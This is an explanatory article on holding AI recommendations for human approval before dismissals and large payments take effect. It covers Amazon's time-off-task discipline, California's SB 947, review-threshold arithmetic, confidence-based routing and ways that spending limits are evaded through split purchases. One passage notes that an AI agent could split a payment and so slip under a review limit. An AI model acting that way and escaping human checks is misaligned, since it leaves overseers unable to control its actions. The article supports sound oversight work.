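# Human review of AI recommendations on dismissals and high-value transactions before they take effect

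## What review before effect means

Human review before effect means that an AI system proposes an action and the organisation does not carry it out until a person approves it. Some employers use it before disciplining or dismissing a worker, and some finance departments use it before releasing a large payment or trade. Most of the rules for dismissals come from employment and data protection law, while most of those for payments come from the company's own financial controls.

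An *AI recommendation* is any score, ranking, flag or proposed action from an AI system that an organisation could act on. Even a list of workers sorted by idle minutes is a recommendation if managers discipline the workers at the top. A *checkpoint* is the point in a process where the organisation holds the recommendation so that it has no effect until a person, the *reviewer*, approves it. A reviewer who changes or rejects the recommendation *overrides* it. *Dismissal* means ending a person's employment, which US law calls termination. *Deactivation* is the usual word for a ride-hailing or delivery platform closing a worker's account.

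### From recommendation to record

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) set out a dismissal procedure for JFK8, its warehouse on Staten Island, New York. TOT stands for time off task, the minutes the software records a worker as being away from the assigned job. The software is more like a stopwatch than a learning system, but managers act on its output as they would on a learning system's.

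The software adds up every gap of five minutes or more in a worker's shift, and its recommendation is a ranking of workers by their totals. Each manager starts with the "top offender". Amazon attached fixed consequences to the totals. A total of 30 to 59 minutes brings a first written warning, 60 to 119 minutes in a day brings a final warning, and two hours or more brings dismissal. A worker already on a final warning is dismissed at 30 minutes.

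Each notice is then held until the manager has had what Amazon calls a "seek to understand" conversation with the worker. If the total points to a final warning or a dismissal, the conversation takes place in an office with someone from human resources, and the worker writes a statement. The hold is short because the manager must deliver the notice by the end of the worker's next scheduled shift.

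In the review, the manager subtracts 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 for each paid break, and asks whether anything else, such as a fault in the labour tracking, explains the gaps. A small correction can change the outcome. For example, if the raw total is 170 minutes, subtracting the meetings and two paid breaks leaves 124, which means dismissal. If the manager accepts that a tracking fault accounts for ten of those minutes, 114 remain, and a worker with a clean file gets a final warning instead.

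The manager and human resources reach the decision together. HR reads the notes, advises on the level of discipline and approves the manager's draft. Amazon's wording for this last step, "HRA will approve", suggests that approval is expected, although an earlier line allows HR to find that the case warrants no notice. The dismissal takes effect when the manager delivers it. HR files the conversation notes and supporting documents, which would be needed for an appeal.

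A supplier payment goes through the same stages. Suppose a company's software reads an invoice for €480,000 from a long-standing supplier, matches it to a purchase order and proposes to pay that afternoon. The payment system holds the money until a second person approves, a control accountants call maker-checker. The reviewer compares the invoice with the contract and the delivery note, notices that the bank details are new, and telephones the supplier on a number already on file. The reviewer can then approve the payment, change it or reject it. The payment takes effect when the bank sends the money. The record should show who approved it, when, on what evidence and for what reason.

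If the software sends the payment at five o'clock unless somebody objects, the company no longer has a checkpoint, even if the same person looks at the same screen.

### Supervision, audit and appeal

That five o'clock deadline illustrates the distinction between a gate and a switch in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). A person is a gate if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution. A person is a switch if the process runs by default and the person can stop or redirect it. The paper cites an older scale of automation levels that places the two next to each other. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes it within a set time. This one-step difference matters when the reviewer is ill, because a level 5 system waits and a level 6 system acts.

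Review before effect is a gate. People often confuse it with three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | When a person acts | If nobody acts | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before effect | Before the action | Nothing happens | This decision |
| Supervision of a running system | While the system works | The action goes ahead | This decision, if there is time, and the system's next ones |
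| Audit | Afterwards, on samples or totals | The action stands | The rules, the software and later decisions |
| Appeal | Afterwards, when the affected person complains | The action stands | This decision, as far as anyone can reverse it |

Supervision is the broadest of these. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when necessary, to reduce its risks. They divide oversight into layers, in which real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look at aggregate behaviour and may retrain or redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. The real-time layer can include a checkpoint, but it can also include a person watching a dashboard while the system acts on its own.

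A committee that meets on Fridays to go through the week's proposed dismissals is reviewing them if nobody has been dismissed yet. If it reads the same files after the dismissal letters have gone out, it is auditing them, though the work may look the same to those in the room. Baum and Laux make the general point that a person must be able to intervene before the output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed.

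An appeal happens only if the affected person starts it and the rules allow them to. At JFK8, hourly staff with at least 90 days' employment could appeal some disciplinary actions to the site leader or to a panel with a majority of fellow workers, but managers and temporary agency staff could not. A review before effect covers every case the organisation holds for review, including those of workers who would never have appealed.

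Baum and Laux doubt that requiring approval before a decision takes effect always protects better than outside monitoring. Someone who must approve every item becomes part of the process and may lose the distance needed to criticise it, whereas a well-prepared monitor outside the process may notice more. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level when one person has to both approve and monitor. Their objection to treating a signature as a safeguard is fair, but a monitor who notices a fraudulent transfer the next morning is too late to prevent it.

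### Actions that are hard to undo

The timing of review matters more when a later correction could repair less of the harm. Two rates measure reviewers' accuracy. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that they override. If 20 of 1,000 proposed payments are wrong and reviewers stop 15 of them, the catch rate is 75%. If they also block 49 of the 980 correct payments, the false override rate is 5%.

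Suppose each wrong payment would cost €480,000, 2% of proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch 75% of the errors. Review before effect then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.75 × €480,000, or €7,200 per proposal. An audit that finds the same share of errors a month later saves only what the company can still recover. If it can recover 90% of the money, as it might from an honest supplier it paid twice, the audit saves €6,480 per proposal, and review before effect saves only €720 more. If it can recover 10%, because the money went to a thief's account, the audit saves €720 and review before effect saves €6,480 more. The company has to weigh that gain against the cost of delaying every payment and wrongly blocking some good ones.

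The figures are invented, and the assumption that audit and review find the same errors favors review. An auditor has more time and can see patterns across cases, such as one team whose members appear on the list far too often. The recoverable share is harder to estimate for dismissals. An employer can reinstate a worker and pay the lost wages, but cannot undo the harm of months in which the worker could not pay the rent.

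### The Baltimore warehouse

The best-known dispute about such a process concerns an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. Lecher (2019), in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, reported for The Verge on a letter that a lawyer for Amazon had signed the year before. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the letter went to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices, after a worker complained about his dismissal. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" "without input from supervisors". She also wrote that between August 2017 and September 2018 Amazon dismissed "hundreds" of workers for missing productivity quotas.

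An Amazon spokesperson told Lecher there had been about 300 dismissals. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the site had about 2,500 full-time staff, so roughly one in eight lost their jobs this way in just over a year.

Amazon also told The Verge that supervisors could override the process. It denied to KUOW, a public radio station in Seattle, that an automatic system dismissed anyone. It said that its lawyer's statements about the system's decision-making power were wrong and that it was correcting the record with the board. KUOW's account of the letter is less stark than the famous sentence, because it says managers asked workers about their absences every day and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. But it also says that dismissal followed automatically after several warnings.

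On that account, a warning went out unless a manager stopped it, so a tired or busy manager could let it through by doing nothing. Under the Staten Island guidelines, HR had to approve each notice. California has now chosen something closer to the Staten Island approach. From July 2027, its SB 947 will require a person to corroborate an automated system's output before an employer that relies primarily on that output dismisses anyone.

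But neither a gate nor a switch guarantees that anybody examines the case. In its reply about overrides, Amazon described what supervisors could do. To judge the process, one would need to know how many proposed warnings and dismissals they stopped, and how many of those they let through were wrong. **The main question about any checkpoint is whether reviewers use the override they have.** They may not, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experimenters have studied this bias in many settings. Approving a recommendation without examining it at all is usually called *rubber-stamping*.

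The majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which is responsible for labour, obtained an Amazon spreadsheet of disciplinary actions that gives a partial view of review at other warehouses. In one entry, from December 2023, a worker had 48 minutes of idle time and explained that he had needed the restroom several times. His manager exempted 14 minutes for the walks there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34. The manager did change the machine's figure, but on the Staten Island scale, 48 minutes and 34 minutes bring the same first warning. If similar thresholds applied at the worker's warehouse, the correction could not have altered the outcome.

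The managers who conduct such reviews also have their own targets. One told the committee's staff that her superiors blamed weak results on her doing too few checks on the slowest workers. This is only one interview, but by her account she had a reason to let warnings stand.

The number of disciplinary notices is weak evidence that managers lacked time to discuss each one. Amazon issued more than 13,000 at its Staten Island warehouse in the year to April 2020, when about 5,300 people worked there, according to The Japan Times (2022). That is about 36 a day, or nine hours of conversation spread over all the site's managers if each notice took 15 minutes. The count also leaves out any flags that managers looked into and dropped, which would be the most useful to see. Motherboard reported that Amazon has said under 1% of its dismissals in 2019 were for time off task or low productivity.

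### How common the tools are

Amazon is an extreme case of a common practice. In the OECD study *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries by telephone between June and August 2024. They asked about algorithmic management, which is software that wholly or partly automates what managers used to do. The OECD's brief on the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the shares of managers whose firms had such tools.

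| | Any tool | Instructing workers | Monitoring workers | Evaluating workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Within Europe, the overall figure was 76% in Italy, 78% in Germany and Spain, and 81% in France. These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include scheduling software, tools that only collect data, and many tools that contain no AI. The figure for software that sanctions poor performance, the category closest to dismissal, was 14% across all six countries, compared with 23% for software that rewards good performance.

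The brief has no figure for how many firms hold a recommendation until a person approves it. Nearly nine in ten managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, but the options were guidelines, risk assessments, audits, ethics officers, complaint channels and consultation of workers, none of which requires a person to approve a recommendation before it takes effect. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, found that most current tools in European workplaces assist managers and do not fully automate decisions. A person is therefore usually involved, but the finding does not show what that person does.

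Six in ten managers said the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of users reported at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions. Difficulty following the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health followed at 27% each.

### Two aims that can come apart

The managers' top two concerns match two reasons for requiring a person's approval. One is to prevent errors, which is hard when the reviewer cannot follow the software's reasoning. The other is to make someone answerable, so that a dismissed worker or a defrauded company can ask a named person why it happened.

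A signature often serves only one of the two aims of review, catching errors and making someone answerable for the decision. Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe, and they warn against giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so. A manager who sees only a total of idle minutes, has no access to the scanner logs and must sign by the end of the shift is formally answerable but will catch few errors. Conversely, software that automatically blocks any invoice the company has already paid prevents a costly mistake every time it works, without anyone signing anything.

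Holding reviewers more strictly accountable can even make their decisions worse. A reviewer who is blamed for approving bad payments but not for blocking good ones can stay out of trouble by blocking more payments, which leaves suppliers with valid invoices waiting for their money.

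## Choosing which decisions to hold for review

Holding a decision for review delays it, even when the AI's recommendation is correct, and takes up a reviewer's time. A company that pays 2,000 invoices a day therefore has to choose which ones to hold, while an employer that dismisses 20 people a year may be able to review every dismissal.

The most obvious factors are how much the organisation could lose and how much of that loss it could reverse. A worker's loss of livelihood should count too, even though it never appears in the organisation's accounts. The software's error rate also matters, because if the system is almost always right, reviewers spend their day reading correct recommendations. Unfamiliar cases, such as the first invoice from a new supplier or a worker on an unusual shift pattern, deserve more suspicion than the average error rate suggests, since that average comes mostly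 from familiar cases. The main reason not to hold a decision is the cost of delay, which is close to nothing for an invoice due in 30 days but can be large for a trade whose price moves by the minute.

Canada applies factors like these to whole systems. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for automated decision systems, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places a system on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact, and any system above the lowest level needs a peer review, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The level is useful for deciding how carefully to examine a system, but not for choosing which of its decisions to hold for review, since the same payment software may handle both a $90 invoice and a $900,000 one.

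### Singapore's four grades

Singapore has guidance on AI agents that applies to single actions. Agents are software that plans and carries out tasks over several steps, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. The digital ministry (MDDI) launched the guidance for organisations at Davos in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current version, 1.5, in May (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA grades human involvement as follows.

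| Grade | What the person does | Which payments wait for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | All of them |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | All of them |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps and failures | Those above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit later | None |

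IMDA suggests placing checkpoints at high-stakes or irreversible actions and at unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, for instance on purchases above a certain sum. These suggestions draw on a longer list of risk factors. Some make an error more harmful, such as a low tolerance for mistakes in the field or an action that is hard to undo. Others make an error more likely, such as a complex task, or an agent that chooses its own steps and reads untrusted websites.

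IMDA gives "making payments" as an example of an irreversible action. Applied literally, this would mean holding every payment, but the third grade lets small ones through because there are too many to review. IMDA concedes that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale" and warns that constant requests for approval can themselves cause automation bias and fatigue. If the approvers cannot be reached, it recommends that the system refuse the action by default.

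Dayos, a Singapore software company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. To decide which requests needed an engineer, the company scored each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer also audits a biweekly sample of the automatic actions.

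The third of Dayos's questions could mislead a less careful company into automating an action because it is hard to review, even though that does not make it safe to automate. Dayos avoids this mistake by not letting the agent do the riskiest work at all. Companies can easily overlook this option when they think only about where to require approval.

### When a review pays for itself

IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own amount. One way to do so is to compare what an average review saves with what it costs. Let *e* be the share of AI recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *L* the loss the organisation avoids when a reviewer catches an error. A review then saves *e·c·L* on average. But reviewers also do some damage. A share 1 − *e* of recommendations are correct, reviewers wrongly override a share *f* of those, and each false override costs *M*. If one review costs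 *k*, in staff time and ordinary delay, then review pays when

*e·c·L* − (1 − *e*)·*f·M* > *k*

Suppose 0.5% of the payments a company's software proposes are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of these errors and block 1% of the good payments. The company loses 80% of the money it sends in error. Each good payment that reviewers block costs it $200 in late fees and phone calls, and each review costs $40.

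For a payment of *S* dollars, a review saves 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.8 × *S*, or 0.0024 × *S*. False overrides cost 0.995 × 0.01 × $200, or $1.99 per review. The saving therefore has to exceed $41.99, which it does for payments above about $17,500.

This threshold depends heavily on the catch rate. If tired or hurried reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, the saving drops to 0.0004 × *S* and the threshold rises to about $105,000. Reviewing a $30,000 payment gains the company about $30 on average at a catch rate of 60%, but loses about $30 at 10%. Raising the threshold would prevent these losses, but it would also remove the only human check on payments below $105,000, so a company that can improve its review should try that first. Either way, it needs measured values for *c* and *f*, which it can get only by testing its reviewers.

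The same arithmetic can also be a reason not to hold some trades. In this example, a review saves 0.24% of the sum. If the market moves while the reviewer reads, and the delay costs 0.3% of the sum on average, review loses money on large trades as well as small ones. The company then has to control the risk in another way, such as a fixed limit that the software cannot exceed.

The calculation assumes that the software is wrong equally often for large and small payments, and for old and new suppliers. If the software is wrong about 5% of first invoices from new suppliers, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold for those invoices falls to about $1,750. A company with good records can therefore use several thresholds.

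### Why employers usually hold every dismissal

Suppose an employer's software recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 5% are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the wrong ones and override 3% of the right ones.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Workers wrongly dismissed | 50 | 25 |
| Workers kept who should have gone | 0 | 28.5 |
| All errors | 50 | 53.5 |

The number of wrongful dismissals halves, but the total error rate rises from 5% to 5.35%, so somebody who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reviewers had made things worse.

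Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each error is. A worker who should have gone but stays costs the employer some output, and perhaps the patience of colleagues. The employer can watch the worker's performance and propose the dismissal again in a month. A wrongful dismissal is harder to undo. It may also cost the worker health insurance, in some countries, and the good reference that would have led to the next job. (There are exceptions. Wrongly keeping a worker who is violent, or who is stealing from customers, may be the worse error, and an employer in that position can suspend the worker on full pay while the review goes on.)

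With these rates, the rule becomes 0.025 × *L* − 0.0285 × *M* > *k*. If a review takes $300 of managers' time and wrongly keeping a worker costs $5,000, review is worthwhile when a wrongful dismissal does more than $17,700 of harm. For someone who earns $40,000 a year, that is a little over five months' pay.

Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on whose losses *L* includes. If only one wrongly dismissed worker in ten wins a claim, and the average award is $50,000, the employer expects to pay $5,000 per wrongful dismissal. If *L* includes only that amount, the review costs more than it saves, but it is well worth having once *L* also includes the worker's losses. This is one reason the law does not leave the choice entirely to employers.

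Every dismissal takes away somebody's whole job. An employer could still set a review threshold, as it does for payments, but in practice no dismissal is as minor as a $50 payment. Dismissals are also far rarer than payments, and delaying one by a few days costs the employer only a few days' wages, usually in return for some work. In IMDA's recruitment example, X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software, similarly keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection because it treats recruitment as a high-impact field.

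The argument for holding every dismissal gets weaker as the number of dismissals grows. If a ride-hailing platform proposes thousands of deactivations a week, its reviewers may approve each one in seconds, and the catch rate, on which the calculation depends, then falls towards zero. The platform would do better to propose fewer deactivations or employ more reviewers than to exempt some drivers from review.

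### Routing by confidence

Some recommendations are more likely to be wrong than others, which an average error rate does not show. If the software could identify the ones likely to be wrong, an organisation could send those to a person and let the rest through.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives the same rule for AI agents, which should pass a case to a person when their probability of being right falls below 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). For a $10,000 payment with $8,000 at risk and a $40 review, that threshold is 1 − 40/8,000, or 99.5%.

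This version assumes that the reviewer is always right. Less accurate reviewers lower the cut-off, so fewer cases are worth sending to them. With the reviewers from the payment example, who catch 60% of errors and block 1% of good payments, the cut-off for the same payment falls to 99.1%. If they catch only 10% of errors, it falls to 94.8%.

*Learning to defer* is a family of methods in which the routing software learns from both the reviewers' record and the model's, and sends a person the cases that the person is more likely to get right. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats abstention as the special case with one expert and a constant penalty for deferring. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's performance change with the amount of work already done, and sets upper and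 lower limits on the workload. That is closer to an office, where the two-hundredth invoice of the day gets less attention than the tenth. Because sending reviewers more cases can reduce the share of errors they catch, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

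Routing of this kind fails on confident errors, because a wrong recommendation with a high score takes effect without review. The payment example would need scores that reliably separate 99.1% from 99.5%, and current language models fall far short of that when they state their own confidence.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one flagship model from each of six AI companies on 41 questions of the sort a junior analyst might get at a hedge fund. The models had to find the answers in a folder of invented financial documents, many of them irrelevant, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model answered each question three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put 118 of its 123 answers in the top confidence band, with an average confidence of 98.4, and got 81% of those right. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or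 more. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, and under a provisional regrading this share falls to about 50%. Even then, holding only answers with a confidence below 80 for review would let about half of the errors through.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks that included loan approval and also found overconfidence, in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This makes confidence scores less useful for choosing which decisions to hold for review, because it pushes the scores for hard and easy cases closer together.

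A model's confidence scores can rank cases usefully even when they are far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model for its chances of resolving each of 87 open problems in mathematics. It gave itself 62% on average and resolved 10%. Yet in a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved problem, the resolved one had the higher score about 71% of the time. A company with such a model could ignore the stated percentages and send the lowest-scoring tenth of its cases to a reviewer. But it should first check that the model is right more often when its scores are higher. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five out of six models either did not predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

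The set-up around the model also matters. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament by topic, using eight reasonable configurations. All eight were right about 70% of the time. Yorke then flagged every answer with a score below 0.99, which sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers to review, depending on the configuration. Part of this spread may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, because when a model reasons before it answers, the procedure could pick up a number from before the final answer. A company could easily make the same mistake and would notice only by comparing the scores with the results.

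Doku (2026) argues in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that confidence is a good guide for routing when the uncertainty comes from missing data, but a poor one when conditions have changed. Doku tested this on film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. For new users, removing the least confident predictions made the rest steadily more accurate. For later ratings by existing users, removing the least confident 10% helped, but removing more made the average error higher than if none had been removed. The system had plenty of data on these users, but some of it was out of date.

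In a payment department, the software's confidence should be low for an invoice from a new supplier, which has no history, so the invoice should go to a reviewer. But its confidence may be very high when a thief takes over the email account of a supplier the company has paid for ten years, because the software has hundreds of matching invoices and only the bank details are new. Training a separate detector on last year's exceptions does not solve this, since in Doku's tests such detectors lost about half of their advantage over guessing when applied to new data. Doku recommends sorting past cases that the system has not seen into bands by confidence and checking that accuracy rises from each band to the next.

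Some companies might use a second model instead, and ask a person to review the decision when the two disagree. That catches an error only if the models don't both make it. Sánchez found that the six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of that tendency depended on the grading. In Yorke's experiment, there were 191 questions on which all eight configurations agreed with each other but not with the human coders.

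It thus makes sense to add cases to the queue when confidence is low, but not to remove them just because it is high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule consistent with this, in which the agent must ask a person if its chance of success is below a cut-off, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so an action that is irreversible or over the limit goes to a person even when the model is confident.

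The organisation should also apply the rule in ordinary software, outside the model. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed widely in when they acted and when they asked. GPT-5-mini tended to act once a prediction was about 53% likely to be right, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to ask until that likelihood reached about 91%. Training one small model to compare the costs explicitly made its choices almost perfect, but only when the prompt included the prediction's likely accuracy. Without that figure, it chose correctly about 84% of the time. A finance department will seldom have such a figure for each invoice.

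### Staying under the threshold

A spending limit does not depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability, but people who know the limit can try to get around it. VA OIG's *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018) defines a *split purchase* as one that a cardholder divides into two or more to avoid the limit on a single purchase. US government auditors have looked for split purchases for years. At one veterans' hospital, 37 of 130 sampled purchases were split, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. One employee bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, just under the $3,000 limit, and made another purchase 22 minutes later.

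In a wider audit that FEDweek reported, an inspector general matched card purchases by details such as date, merchant and card number, and found some 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million. Each was below the $10,000 threshold at which closer scrutiny began. These were only potential cases, because two purchases from one shop on the same day can be innocent. Split purchases also tend to recur. NARA OIG's *NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) lists them at the US National Archives as a repeat finding from an earlier audit, and the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) found several more.

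These cases involve people with purchase cards, but a thief who learns that a company's software pays anything under $17,500 without review has the same incentive to stay below the limit. An AI agent could also split a payment without anyone intending to evade the limit, for example by paying in instalments. Either way, the error rate just below the threshold may be well above the average the company used to set the threshold.

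The usual answer is a cumulative limit, which counts related payments together. Say a new supplier sends six $17,000 invoices in a month, each slightly too small to justify a review. If the supplier does not exist, all six are false, so one review of the group protects $102,000. With the figures used earlier, that review saves about $245 on average and costs about $42. The software should add up payments by bank account as well as by supplier name, because a thief can more easily invent several names than open several accounts.

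A low cumulative limit would stop payments to every regular supplier within days, so the limit has to be based on what the company expects to pay. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, does this for the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Hardware outside the agent's control blocks any transfer above the ceiling. An error in one salary could still get through if it fitted within the margin.

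Limits by category have a similar weakness because they depend on someone applying the right label. At the US Department of the Interior, information technology purchases need a special approval. MeriTalk reported on an audit of 167 purchases there, which found that staff had wrongly classified 98 of them, worth nearly $40 million, as non-IT, and that these had skipped the approval. If the AI system itself assigns the category, a single mistake can both produce a bad recommendation and exempt it from review.

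Random review catches some of what the fixed rules miss. The company holds a small, unpredictable share of the payments below the threshold. If it holds 2%, a thief who sends 50 small invoices has a 64% chance of having at least one reviewed. Reviewers in the example catch only 60% of bad payments, so the chance that they stop at least one of the invoices is about 45%. That may deter an employee who could lose their job, but probably not a stranger abroad.

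A random sample also gives the company limited information about the cases it otherwise never examines. If 0.5% of small payments are wrong, a sample of 200 contains no wrong payments about 37% of the time. A sample of that size is much better for detecting a jump in the error rate to 5%, because it would then contain about ten wrong payments.

Reviewing some cases can also be worthwhile even when each review costs more than the harm that case would cause on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors feed into its later actions, as when a wrong bank account in a supplier record misdirects every payment that follows. If errors stay separate, the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. If they spread, it can be cheapest to review only some actions. In one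 example, the harm from a single action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it, but the cheapest policy is still to review about a fifth of the actions.

Dismissals can escape review in much the same way. Under Amazon's Staten Island rules, 30 minutes of idle time are enough to dismiss a worker who is already on a final warning. An employer that reviewed only the dismissal would look at the 30 minutes and might never examine the warning that made them grounds for dismissal. The reviewer therefore needs the power to reopen earlier warnings. The employer also needs to hold actions that amount to a dismissal, such as cutting a worker's shifts to zero.

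## What the law requires before a dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it will require a person to check some automated dismissals before they take effect. The EU adopted a stricter rule in 2024, but it protects only people who work through platforms, and most member states missed the deadline for writing it into national law. Colorado's new act, which applies from January 2027, offers a human review only after the decision.

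### Sole and primary reliance

SB 947 applies to any *automated decision system*, its term for software that uses AI, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement about people. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), excludes calculators and databases, among other tools. An employer with software like Amazon's on Staten Island might argue that the software is only a calculator when it adds up idle minutes, but a ranking of workers by those minutes looks much more like a score.

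Under SB 947, an employer's duties depend on how heavily it relied on the system. It may never discipline or dismiss someone by relying *solely* on the software. If it relies *primarily* on the software's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. It may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the employer gives the output less weight than that, SB 947 requires no corroboration.

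The law does not define "primarily", and some cases could reasonably be argued either way. Suppose software ranks 200 workers, and a manager reads the files of the bottom ten and dismisses four of them. The manager chose the four from their files, which suggests that the ranking was not the main reason. But nobody would have opened those files without the ranking, and some of the other 190 workers may have worse files.

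The law also restricts only how the employer uses the output. Employment in California is generally at will, so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not an unlawful one such as race. If a reviewer cannot confirm a productivity score, the employer must disregard the score, but it may still dismiss the worker on other grounds.

When the employer tells the worker about the decision, it must give them a separate written notice. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and mention the ban on retaliation. The worker can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used. SB 947 sets no deadline for this description and does not require the employer to reconsider.

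The worker may therefore learn about the score only after losing the job. Unlike Amazon's Staten Island guidelines, SB 947 does not require the reviewer to speak to the worker first.

### What the reviewer has to look at

Under SB 947, the reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data that the system gathered or relied on for its output, or with other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. The reviewer can therefore use the system's data alone.

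In a hypothetical warehouse, packers have a target of 40 parcels an hour. The software recommends dismissing anyone who averages under 34 over four weeks. One packer worked 160 hours and has 5,120 parcels in the scan log, or 32 an hour. The reviewer opens the log, counts the parcels, checks the hours against the timesheet, gets 32 again and approves the dismissal.

But the scanner at her bench had missed one parcel in nine. She had actually packed 5,760, or 36 an hour, which is above the cut-off. The reviewer would have found this by checking the dispatch records, and might have found it by asking her, but did neither, and the wording of SB 947 arguably doesn't require either step.

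Rechecking the same data can still catch some errors. If the software had counted a week of sick leave as working time, the reviewer would find 5,120 parcels in 120 hours, or almost 43 an hour, and stop the dismissal. The reviewer might also notice that some of the worker's parcels were logged under a colleague's name. But the reviewer can't tell from the log that it missed some parcels entirely, or that her bench handles bulky goods and nobody there reaches 34 an hour.

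This limits the catch rate. Suppose that 20% of the software's wrong recommendations come from wrong hours or sums, 50% from missing scans and 30% from benches where the target makes no sense. A reviewer who uses only the log and the timesheets can then catch at most 20% of the errors. In the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 recommended dismissals were wrong, at least 40 of those 50 workers would still lose their jobs. The percentages for each cause are invented, and the limit would be higher at a warehouse with good scanners and bad timesheets.

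A reviewer would be more likely to catch a mistake if the system kept richer data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California's lower house, describes a company whose AI cameras penalised van drivers when other cars cut them off. Recounting the penalties would only confirm them, so a reviewer would need to watch the footage, which the system had also collected, to see the other car.

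The law can reasonably be read to require more than recounting. To corroborate usually means to support with further evidence. The reviewer must also corroborate "the decision", and a correct score does not by itself justify a dismissal. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, advises employers that a manager or HR will need to go through evaluations, files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. That overstates the text, which makes all of these optional, but employers who follow such advice will run better reviews than the minimum. No court has had reason to settle the question, because the law is not yet in force.

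### How the independent investigation disappeared

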